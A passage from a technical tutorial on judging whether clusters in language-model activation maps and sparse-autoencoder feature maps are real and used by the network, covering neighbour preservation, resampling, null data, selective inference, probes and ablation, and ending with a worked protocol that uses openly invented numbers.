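This makes their cluster counts hard to interpret. In Gemma-2-2B, they found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7, and they take this as evidence that features in layer 7 have several meanings. But the threshold could have split features that have only one meaning, which would produce the same count. Repeating the count with a threshold of 0.8 would show whether the layers still differ.

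### Maps of descriptions

Some maps of sparse autoencoder features are built from written descriptions of the features instead of the network's vectors. For *ConceptViz*, a language model read texts that activate each feature and wrote a short description of it. Another model turned each description into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and UMAP mapped those vectors. Features that lie close together on such a map have similar descriptions, but not necessarily similar directions.

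The distinction matters because the explanations are sometimes wrong or incomplete. *ConceptViz* gives the example of a feature described as referring to plants and related topics, which puts it in an environmental part of the map. In one of the texts that strongly activated it, "plant" meant a factory. The feature apparently responds to the word as well as to the botanical subject, but its position on the map reflects only the subject.

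Features that respond to the same words can also end up far apart. One user found a feature for superheroes and looked for others that are active on names such as Superman and Batman. Three of them were in groups labelled technical, medical and scientific. At least one also responded strongly to many unrelated things, which are hard to convey in a single explanation.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* maps explanations of 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2. Activations affect the map only through the 16 example texts per feature given to the model that wrote the explanations, although the paper says the map visualises the "activation latent structure".

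This indirect route can itself create groups. The prompt marked the activating tokens in the example texts with double angle brackets, and some explanations describe the brackets as if they were part of the original text. One, for example, describes a feature that responds to interface words highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup. The paper reports a subgroup of features for placeholder markers, including these brackets. At least part of this subgroup is probably an artefact of the prompt.

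Maps of explanations are still useful for searching a large dictionary of features by topic. They would be better evidence about the network if features with similar explanations reliably had similar directions. A researcher could test this by taking random pairs of features and correlating the cosine similarity of their explanation embeddings with that of their directions. Neither paper reports such a test.

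### Misleading neighbours and an alternative to UMAP

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* that UMAP maps of feature directions can also separate similar features and place unrelated ones together. They question whether plotting every feature is useful, since many are of poor quality. Their tool selects features whose explanations match a chosen list of concepts, such as animals or foods, and then compares those features' directions.

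Beside the UMAP map, the tool draws a graph using the ball mapper algorithm. The algorithm picks points as centres until every point lies within a chosen radius of at least one centre. Each centre and the points within that radius form a ball, which becomes a node in the graph. It joins two nodes if their balls share a point.

We can try this on the seven points from the HDBSCAN example: 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 20. With centres at 0, 10 and 20 and a radius of 7, the balls contain {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12} and {20}. No two balls share a point, so the graph has three separate nodes. With a radius of 8, the middle ball also contains 2 and the last ball also contains 12, so the three nodes form a chain.

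The algorithm computes the balls from distances in the original space, so a lack of room in two dimensions can't force distant features into the same node. Yan and colleagues used dictionaries of 65,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. One node contained three features about music albums, two of which were nearest neighbours in the original space, although UMAP had plotted them apart. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which connected the foods with the animals.

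These examples show that the distortion occurs, but not how often. Yan and colleagues report no overall measure, such as the share of neighbours each picture preserves. De Bodt and colleagues found that UMAP preserved neighbours poorly for Wikipedia paragraphs, which suggests that the criticism is justified, but feature directions could behave differently.

With ball mapper, a small change in the radius can join or separate groups, as the seven points show, and the choice of centres also affects the result. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features. Yan and colleagues report that UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers while ball mapper showed several smaller ones, and this limit may have contributed to the difference. To find one feature's neighbours, a list ranked by cosine similarity is simpler and needs no radius.

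### When features cover a continuous shape

Even a perfect clustering of directions can mislead if the network encodes a property on a curve. For example, the directions of 12 month features might be evenly spaced around a circle, 30 degrees apart. Adjacent months then have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but January and July point in opposite directions. If all other features are far away, HDBSCAN links the months through their neighbours and returns one cluster. This is correct, but the cluster label doesn't record the order of the months, and only 4 of the 11 other members are within 60 degrees of any given month. K-means with four clusters would divide the circle into four seasons, although the data don't determine where a season should start.

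Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B using prompts that varied one property at a time, such as the year, temperature, colour or day of the week. PCA showed that the activations for each property lay along a smooth, often curved shape. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually. The shape therefore affects the output and isn't just a product of the plot.

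They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the layer. All five spread each shape over many overlapping features, most of them active on only part of it, even though the same few features could in principle represent every point on a curve that lies in a few dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to a particular decade and others to a particular last digit, which recurs every ten years.

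A larger dictionary may divide the same curve into shorter pieces, in which case the new features don't represent new concepts. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that continuous shapes might explain why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. Two training runs may also divide a curve at different places, so clusters of the resulting directions could differ even though both dictionaries describe the same shape.

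Grouping features by the similarity of their directions may not show which ones belong to the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three properties (colours, days and temperature) and compared five ways of measuring similarity between them. Cosine similarity between the directions failed to recover the three groups. Features for separate parts of a curve can point in quite different directions, and features that jointly span a shape may even be nearly at right angles to one another.

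Measures based on when features are active worked better. One was simply how often one feature is active when another is. Another came from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j are active together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they are active together less often. Features for Monday and Tuesday might rarely be active on the same token, which would give them a strongly negative J. Bhalla and colleagues treat a strong J, whether positive or negative, as evidence that two features belong together.

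This comparison used only nine features, so it doesn't prove that clustering directions always fails. The 2024 team found the days of the week by clustering directions in a different model with a different dictionary. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that HDBSCAN's noise points are unrelated to other features. Some of the features HDBSCAN left unassigned in Gemma could be parts of a shape that their directions don't reveal.

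Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a full dictionary and recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. They warn that the method is unreliable when one feature is part of several shapes, because its activity then mixes signals from all of them.

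## Testing whether a cluster is real and whether the network uses it

Suppose a researcher sees an island of customer emails on a map and writes that the network has a category for refund requests. That sentence makes four claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Main test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group is visible on the map | Compare neighbours on the map with neighbours in the original space | The map did not invent the group | The map put unrelated points together |
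| It exists in the original space | Resampled data and null data | New samples show it, and a featureless cloud does not | It may be an arbitrary slice of a continuum |
| It reflects something learned | An untrained network and raw input statistics | Training created or sharpened it | It was already present in the inputs |
| The network's behaviour depends on it | Ablation or steering | Changing the activations changes the output | No effect found, though the network may have another route |

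A group can pass the first three tests and still have no effect on the network's output. The network can also depend on a property that doesn't form a group.

### Checking an island's neighbours

Let N(i) be the k nearest neighbours of point i in the original space and M(i) its k nearest on the map. Neighbour preservation is the share that the two lists have in common:

preservation(i) = |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

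Trustworthiness also takes into account how wrong the false neighbours are. For each point j that is in M(i) but not in N(i), let r(i, j) be its rank among i's neighbours in the original space, so the nearest point has rank 1. With n points in total,

trust(i) = 1 − 2 / (k(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The factor in front makes the worst possible score 0, as long as k is less than half of n. The score for a map is the average over all its points.

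Trustworthiness can be high even when none of a point's nearest neighbours on the map are among its nearest neighbours in the original space. Suppose a map has 10,000 points, k = 10, and each point's ten map neighbours rank around 500th in the original space. The penalty for each neighbour is its rank minus k, so the penalties for each point sum to about 10 × 490 = 4,900. This gives the map a trustworthiness of about 0.95, although its neighbour preservation is 0. Random neighbours would give a trustworthiness of about 0.5.

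Both measures should be averaged over the island as well as over the whole map. An island of 200 points makes up 2% of a map of 10,000, so if its neighbour preservation were 0 instead of 0.3, the overall average would fall by only 0.006.

Low preservation does not prove that an island is false, because t-SNE may have rearranged the points within it. A useful check is to count how many of each member's ten nearest neighbours in the original space also belong to the island. For an island of 200 points out of 10,000, chance would give 0.2 out of ten. A count of 8 shows that the members are one another's neighbours in the original space, while a count near 0.2 shows that the island is an artefact of the map.

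### Finding the stage that lost a cluster

Sometimes a group that the researcher expected is missing or broken. The precision-recall method of van der Hoorn and colleagues, which the section on settings used to choose a perplexity, can locate the fault. It examines the weighted links between neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points. For a point i with a known group label,

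precision(i) = weight of i's links to its own group / weight of all i's links

recall(i) = t / (t + u)

Here t is the number of group members linked directly to i, and u is the number that i cannot reach by following links inside the group. Suppose a point in a group of 50 has direct links to ten other members. If links inside the group connect all 50, u is 0 and the point's recall is 1. If the group has split into two unconnected halves, u is 25 and recall falls to 10/35, or 0.29. A stricter version of recall counts every member without a direct link to i as missing.

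Low precision means the links already mix the group with others, so running the mapping stage again can't separate them. The cause may be the layer, the distance measure or too high a perplexity. High precision with low recall means the group is in fragments, which a higher perplexity may join. If both are high but the group is still split on the map, the mapping stage caused the split.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues found a split of this last kind in a UMAP map of nerve-fibre paths. Links connected all the members of one class, but another class ran through the middle of it on the map. A second run with the same settings kept the class together. The second map had a higher silhouette score, but the score alone could not show that the first map had misrepresented the links.

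In another of their examples, the problem was the labels. They used 735 recordings of people's movements, labelled with six activities. With UMAP's default settings, one activity had 97% of its link weight inside its own class, while the other five mixed in a group of three and a group of two, so the data apparently had three clusters rather than six. Precision rose considerably when they replaced the labels with three groups found in the original space, but some of that rise is automatic because larger groups have fewer links that cross a border.

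High precision still doesn't show how strong a cluster is, because t-SNE can build the same links for strong and weak clusters.

### Resampling the data

A direct check is to compute the silhouette score from distances in the original space, although a low score can also mean that noise is hiding a real group. Researchers can also test whether the group reappears in new data and whether data without groups scores just as high.

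To answer the first, draw two random samples, each with 80% of the documents, and run the whole pipeline on both. About 64% of the documents will be in both samples, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares how the two runs grouped them. Let A be the number of pairs of points that the first run puts in the same cluster, B the number for the second run, T the number that both runs put together, and P the number of all pairs. Then

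ARI = (T − AB/P) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/P)

AB/P is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. Suppose one run divides six points into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the other divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then A = 3 + 3 = 6, B = 1 + 6 = 7 and P = 15. Both runs group the pair 1–2 and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6, so T = 4. The number expected by chance is 42/15 = 2.8, and the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The two runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%, but much of that agreement would occur by chance.

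The ARI describes the whole clustering, so it may not show whether a particular cluster reappears in the other run. The overlap between a cluster and its best match in the other run is the number of points they share divided by the number in at least one of them. If clusters of 60 and 55 points share 50, the overlap is 50/65 = 0.77.

*Clozing the Gap* (2026) used the ARI to compare five clustering runs on GPT-2's vocabulary. All the scores were far above zero, although they fell as the number of clusters rose. Unrelated groupings would score zero, so these scores show only that the assignments are not arbitrary.

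Even perfect stability does not prove that clusters are real. Choosing the number of clusters by stability is popular (von Luxburg, 2010, *Clustering stability*), but a wrong number can be stable too. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three groups, two of which are close together. With the number of clusters set to two, k-means merges the close pair every time. It also reliably splits a long, featureless cloud across the middle.

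### Comparing with data that have no clusters

Null data show what the pipeline produces when there are no clusters to find. A common choice is to draw the same number of points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations, then repeat every step, including any search for good settings. If the clusters found in the activations score higher than those from each of 99 such datasets, the p-value is 0.01.

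The choice of null data can change the conclusion. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) re-examined a claim, also made previously by its own researchers, that k-means clusters of language-model vectors are hundreds of times better separated than random partitions of the same vectors. Gaussian data with the same covariance but no linguistic structure reproduced these separations to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. K-means is designed to produce well-separated clusters, so it beats a random partition on almost any data.

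The Gaussian comparison is strict because real categories contribute to the covariance that the null data reproduce, so the small excess that remains is a lower bound on the learned structure. But the comparison is too lenient in another respect, because a curved band or a long-tailed cloud can score higher than a Gaussian without containing separate groups.

### Persistent homology

Persistent homology is a mathematical method for finding which structures in a set of points last over a wide range of distances. In its simplest form, it records the distances at which groups merge under single linkage, as HDBSCAN does, but without using core distances.

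Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, applied it to the full activations of a vision transformer trained to sort photographs into ten classes. They scored the groups by purity (the share of images that belong to their group's most common class) and by what they call homogeneity (the share that are in the group containing the most images of their class). For 200 images, purity was above 0.95 at every layer, but this means little in the early layers, where almost every image was alone in one of about 199 groups. Homogeneity was near its minimum of 0.05 in those layers and rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11, where the number of groups fell to 33.

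t-SNE and UMAP played no part in this result, so their distortions can't explain it. But Athreya and Rosen use the class labels to pick the threshold with the best combination of purity and homogeneity. The method therefore shows how well known classes can separate, and gives weaker evidence about an unexpected island. They suggest that without labels, one could choose the threshold at the largest gap between merges. De Bodt and colleagues note that persistent homology can confirm loops seen on a map, but they list the confirmation of visible clusters among the open problems of the field.

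### Why the obvious significance test fails

A standard test for a difference between two clusters is invalid if the same data defined the clusters, and it can give a tiny p-value even when the data form a single group. For example, if you split 1,000 numbers from one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 at their average, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6, and a t-test gives t ≈ 42. That would be overwhelming evidence of a difference if someone had chosen the groups in advance, but here the split guaranteed the difference.

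Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, used simulations to measure how often this error occurs. When two clusters had the same true mean, the ordinary test still found a significant difference in 85% to 100% of the datasets. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) addresses the same error for single coordinates, which a researcher can make by clustering activations and then testing which neurons differ between the clusters.

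Splitting the data doesn't repair the test, because the held-out points are assigned to clusters using the same values that are then tested. Suppose we find the cut at 0 using half of the numbers and apply it to the other half. The averages of the new numbers below and above 0 again differ by about 1.6. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) confirms this with simulations that cluster one half and assign the other half's points to the nearest clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) reports the same failure for k-means.

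Splitting the data does help with other questions, such as whether a cluster name chosen on one half also fits the other. One can also validly test a property that wasn't used in the clustering, such as whether readers who can't see the cluster labels judge the new members to be refund requests, though a difference in that property doesn't prove that there is a gap between clusters. To look for a gap, one can draw a line through two cluster centres from the first half and plot how the second half's points are distributed along it. Two separate groups should produce two humps rather than the single hump of one bell curve.

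Gao and colleagues offer a valid version of the original test, using an approach called selective inference. It calculates how often a difference at least this large would occur among datasets that produce the same two clusters, if the true averages were equal. It requires Gaussian noise with a known variance that is equal in all directions. Chen and Gao allow any unknown covariance and any clustering algorithm, but still assume independent Gaussian points. In their simulations, the two clusters together had at least two more points than the vectors had dimensions. Meeting that condition with GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional vectors would take at least 770 points. Their null hypothesis is that all points in both clusters share one true average. Points spread along a smooth curve would also violate this hypothesis, so rejecting it doesn't establish a gap between the clusters.

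Data thinning splits each vector in two, rather than dividing the points into two sets. If x has Gaussian noise with a known covariance, and e is independent noise with the same covariance, then x + e and x − e are independent. The researcher clusters the points using x + e and tests the clusters using x − e. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, notes that thinning works after clustering, unlike ordinary splitting, but only for certain distributions. The noise covariance of activations is rarely known. When Chen and Gao used the overall sample covariance instead, thinning rejected only about 2% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, so the test was conservative.

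A valid p-value can also be uninformative. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested whether two ways of labelling 5,478 language model states matched the states' positions along a t-SNE axis. The F statistics were 5,285 and 274, both significant far beyond any usual threshold, so the paper recommends comparing effect sizes. These values imply that the first labelling accounts for 49% of the variance along the axis and the second for 9%, though these shares describe the t-SNE map rather than the original space.

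### Did training create the group?

A real cluster may reflect similarities among the inputs rather than anything the network learned. The simplest control is to run the same texts through a network with the same architecture and random weights. Even random layers give similar vectors to similar inputs, and Rauber and colleagues found that most of the digit grouping on their maps was present before training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* reports a more encouraging result for language models, with untrained versions having about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones.

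If the island is equally clear in the untrained network, training was not needed to produce it. The trained network may still use it, so this result doesn't settle the fourth claim.

A second control is to predict which points belong to the island from simple properties of the input: its words, its length, the token's position and the source document. If word counts alone identify 97% of the members, the group probably reflects wording. A stronger check is to rewrite some members without the telltale words and record their activations again, because this separates wording from meaning.

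Shuffling the labels shows how well random labels would match the clusters, so it can establish that a property is associated with them. It can't show that the clusters exist, because the points don't move. If tokens from one document share a label, the shuffle should reassign labels to whole documents rather than to individual tokens.

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divided a model's token vectors into 200 clusters and checked them against ratings that existed independently of the clusters. The ratings covered six attributes of words, including how pleasant a word is and the age at which people learn it. Of the 200 clusters, 73 were sensitive to at least one attribute. The researchers discounted two apparent results for taboo words because each came from a cluster containing only one word with a taboo rating.

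### Names are weak evidence

People and language models can find a theme in almost any list, so a convincing name doesn't show that a cluster is real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and had a language model explain the features. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well as those for trained networks. *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly higher explanation scores for a trained model than for a random one, although the trained model did much better on most tests that used known labels.

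A fair test of a cluster's name needs a comparison. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) shuffled its explanations among the features, which shows how well an explanation scores on a feature it wasn't written for. For clusters, a researcher could mix held-out members with nearby non-members and ask a reader to pick out the members using only the name.

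A cluster's name can also obscure how small the group is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* re-tested a published claim that language models' metaphors about time form two clusters, one of them about weaving. Weaving accounted for only 3.3% of the original responses and was not among the two most common metaphors. Counting the metaphors directly was a better test of the claim than counting dense regions among the vectors.

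### What a probe adds and why a map can miss it

A linear probe finds the direction in the original activation space that best separates two labelled sets. If that direction also separates held-out documents, the activations contain information about the label in a linearly readable form, but later layers may not use it.

A probe can separate classes that don't form visible clusters on a map. Suppose two equally large classes sit at −1 and +1 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The points also vary along 20 other directions, with a standard deviation of 3 in each. A probe that uses only the first direction makes almost no mistakes. But the other 20 directions contribute about 360 to the average squared distance between two points, and belonging to different classes adds only 4. A point's nearest neighbours therefore come from both classes in nearly equal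 numbers. t-SNE and UMAP arrange points by their neighbours, so they would mix the classes.

A direction that the map hides can be as important to the network as one it shows. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both mattered equally for the task, but the easy one accounted for much more of the variance in the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that many methods favour high-variance features as a result. A map may therefore separate points by the easy property and miss the hard one.

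Probes and clusters can also rank networks differently. Earlier work had found that the standard objective for training image classifiers gave the best features for linear classifiers on new tasks. Nguyen and Kornblith compared image classifiers trained with nine objectives and found that several of the others gave better clusters than the standard one.

### Changing the activations

Only an intervention can test whether behaviour depends on the group. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from the average of comparable non-members to the average of the members, and let μ be the average of all the activations. Ablation removes an activation's variation along u, and steering pushes the activation along it:

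ablation: x′ = x − ((x − μ) · u) u

steering: x′ = x + su

The number s sets the strength of the push. The researcher changes x while the network runs and measures the output that should change, such as the probability that the reply offers a refund.

Any large enough change to a network's activations can disrupt it, so the effect of steering needs a comparison. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) compared steering with noise and tested whether steering shifted the result further in the predicted direction. It counted each random seed as one observation, which avoids treating many outputs from one run as independent evidence. When it tested several layers, it applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. For a cluster, good comparison directions include differences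 between random sets of points, scaled to the same length as the cluster's direction. Measuring performance on unrelated texts shows whether steering caused general damage.

If the effect is larger than in the comparisons, the output depends on that direction. This doesn't show that the network treats the group as a separate category, because a direction on a continuous scale could produce the same result. Moving activations across the gap in small steps gives some evidence, since a sudden change in the output would fit a category better than a gradual change would.

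A missing effect is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information along another direction or recompute it later, or the push may have been too weak. The layer also matters, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found when it scored features by whether their effects on the output were interpretable. Scores were low in early layers and higher nearer the output.

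### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher records one vector for each of 20,000 customer emails at layer 16 of a language model. They split the emails in half by sender and map only the first half. One of 12 maps shows an island of 200 emails, mostly refund requests. The numbers below are invented to show how each result affects the claim.

1. **Fix the claim.** The researcher saves the list of members and all the settings, and writes down the claim that layer 16 groups refund requests. The second half of the emails stays unused.
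2. **Look for trivial causes.** They check for duplicates, templates, unusual lengths and very long vectors. Forty of the emails turn out to be copies of one web form, so they keep one copy and draw the map again. The island survives with 161 members.
3. **Check the neighbours.** On average, 8 of a member's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are also members, compared with 0.16 by chance. If the number had been close to chance, they would have rejected the island as a map artefact and stopped.
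4. **Test whether it exists.** They run HDBSCAN on the prepared vectors, without t-SNE, for 50 random subsamples. In 46 of them, one cluster overlaps the island by at least 0.75. None of 99 Gaussian datasets produces a cluster that is as well separated.
5. **Use the second half once.** A new email counts as a member if at least six of its ten nearest emails in the first half are members. This rule selects 170 emails, and a fresh HDBSCAN run on the second half finds nearly the same group. Readers who don't know which emails are members judge 85% of them, and 3% of a random comparison set, to be refund requests.
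6. **Test whether training matters.** An untrained network shows no such group. Word counts identify 70% of the members, so wording explains part of it. But when the researcher rewrites the original 161 emails without "refund" or "money back", 120 stay in the group.
7. **Intervene.** Ablating the group's direction lowers the share of replies that offer a refund by 2 percentage points. Twenty comparison directions change it by between −3 and +3 points, so the effect is no larger than chance would produce.

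The evidence supports the first three claims but not the fourth. The researcher should report the failed test along with the others, the number of maps and layers they tried, the share of noise points, and the size of every effect. A summary could read: "Layer 16 groups refund requests, and wording explains only part of the grouping. The group also appeared in a second set of emails but not in an untrained network. Removing the group's direction changed replies no more than removing comparison directions did, so we do not claim that the model uses it."
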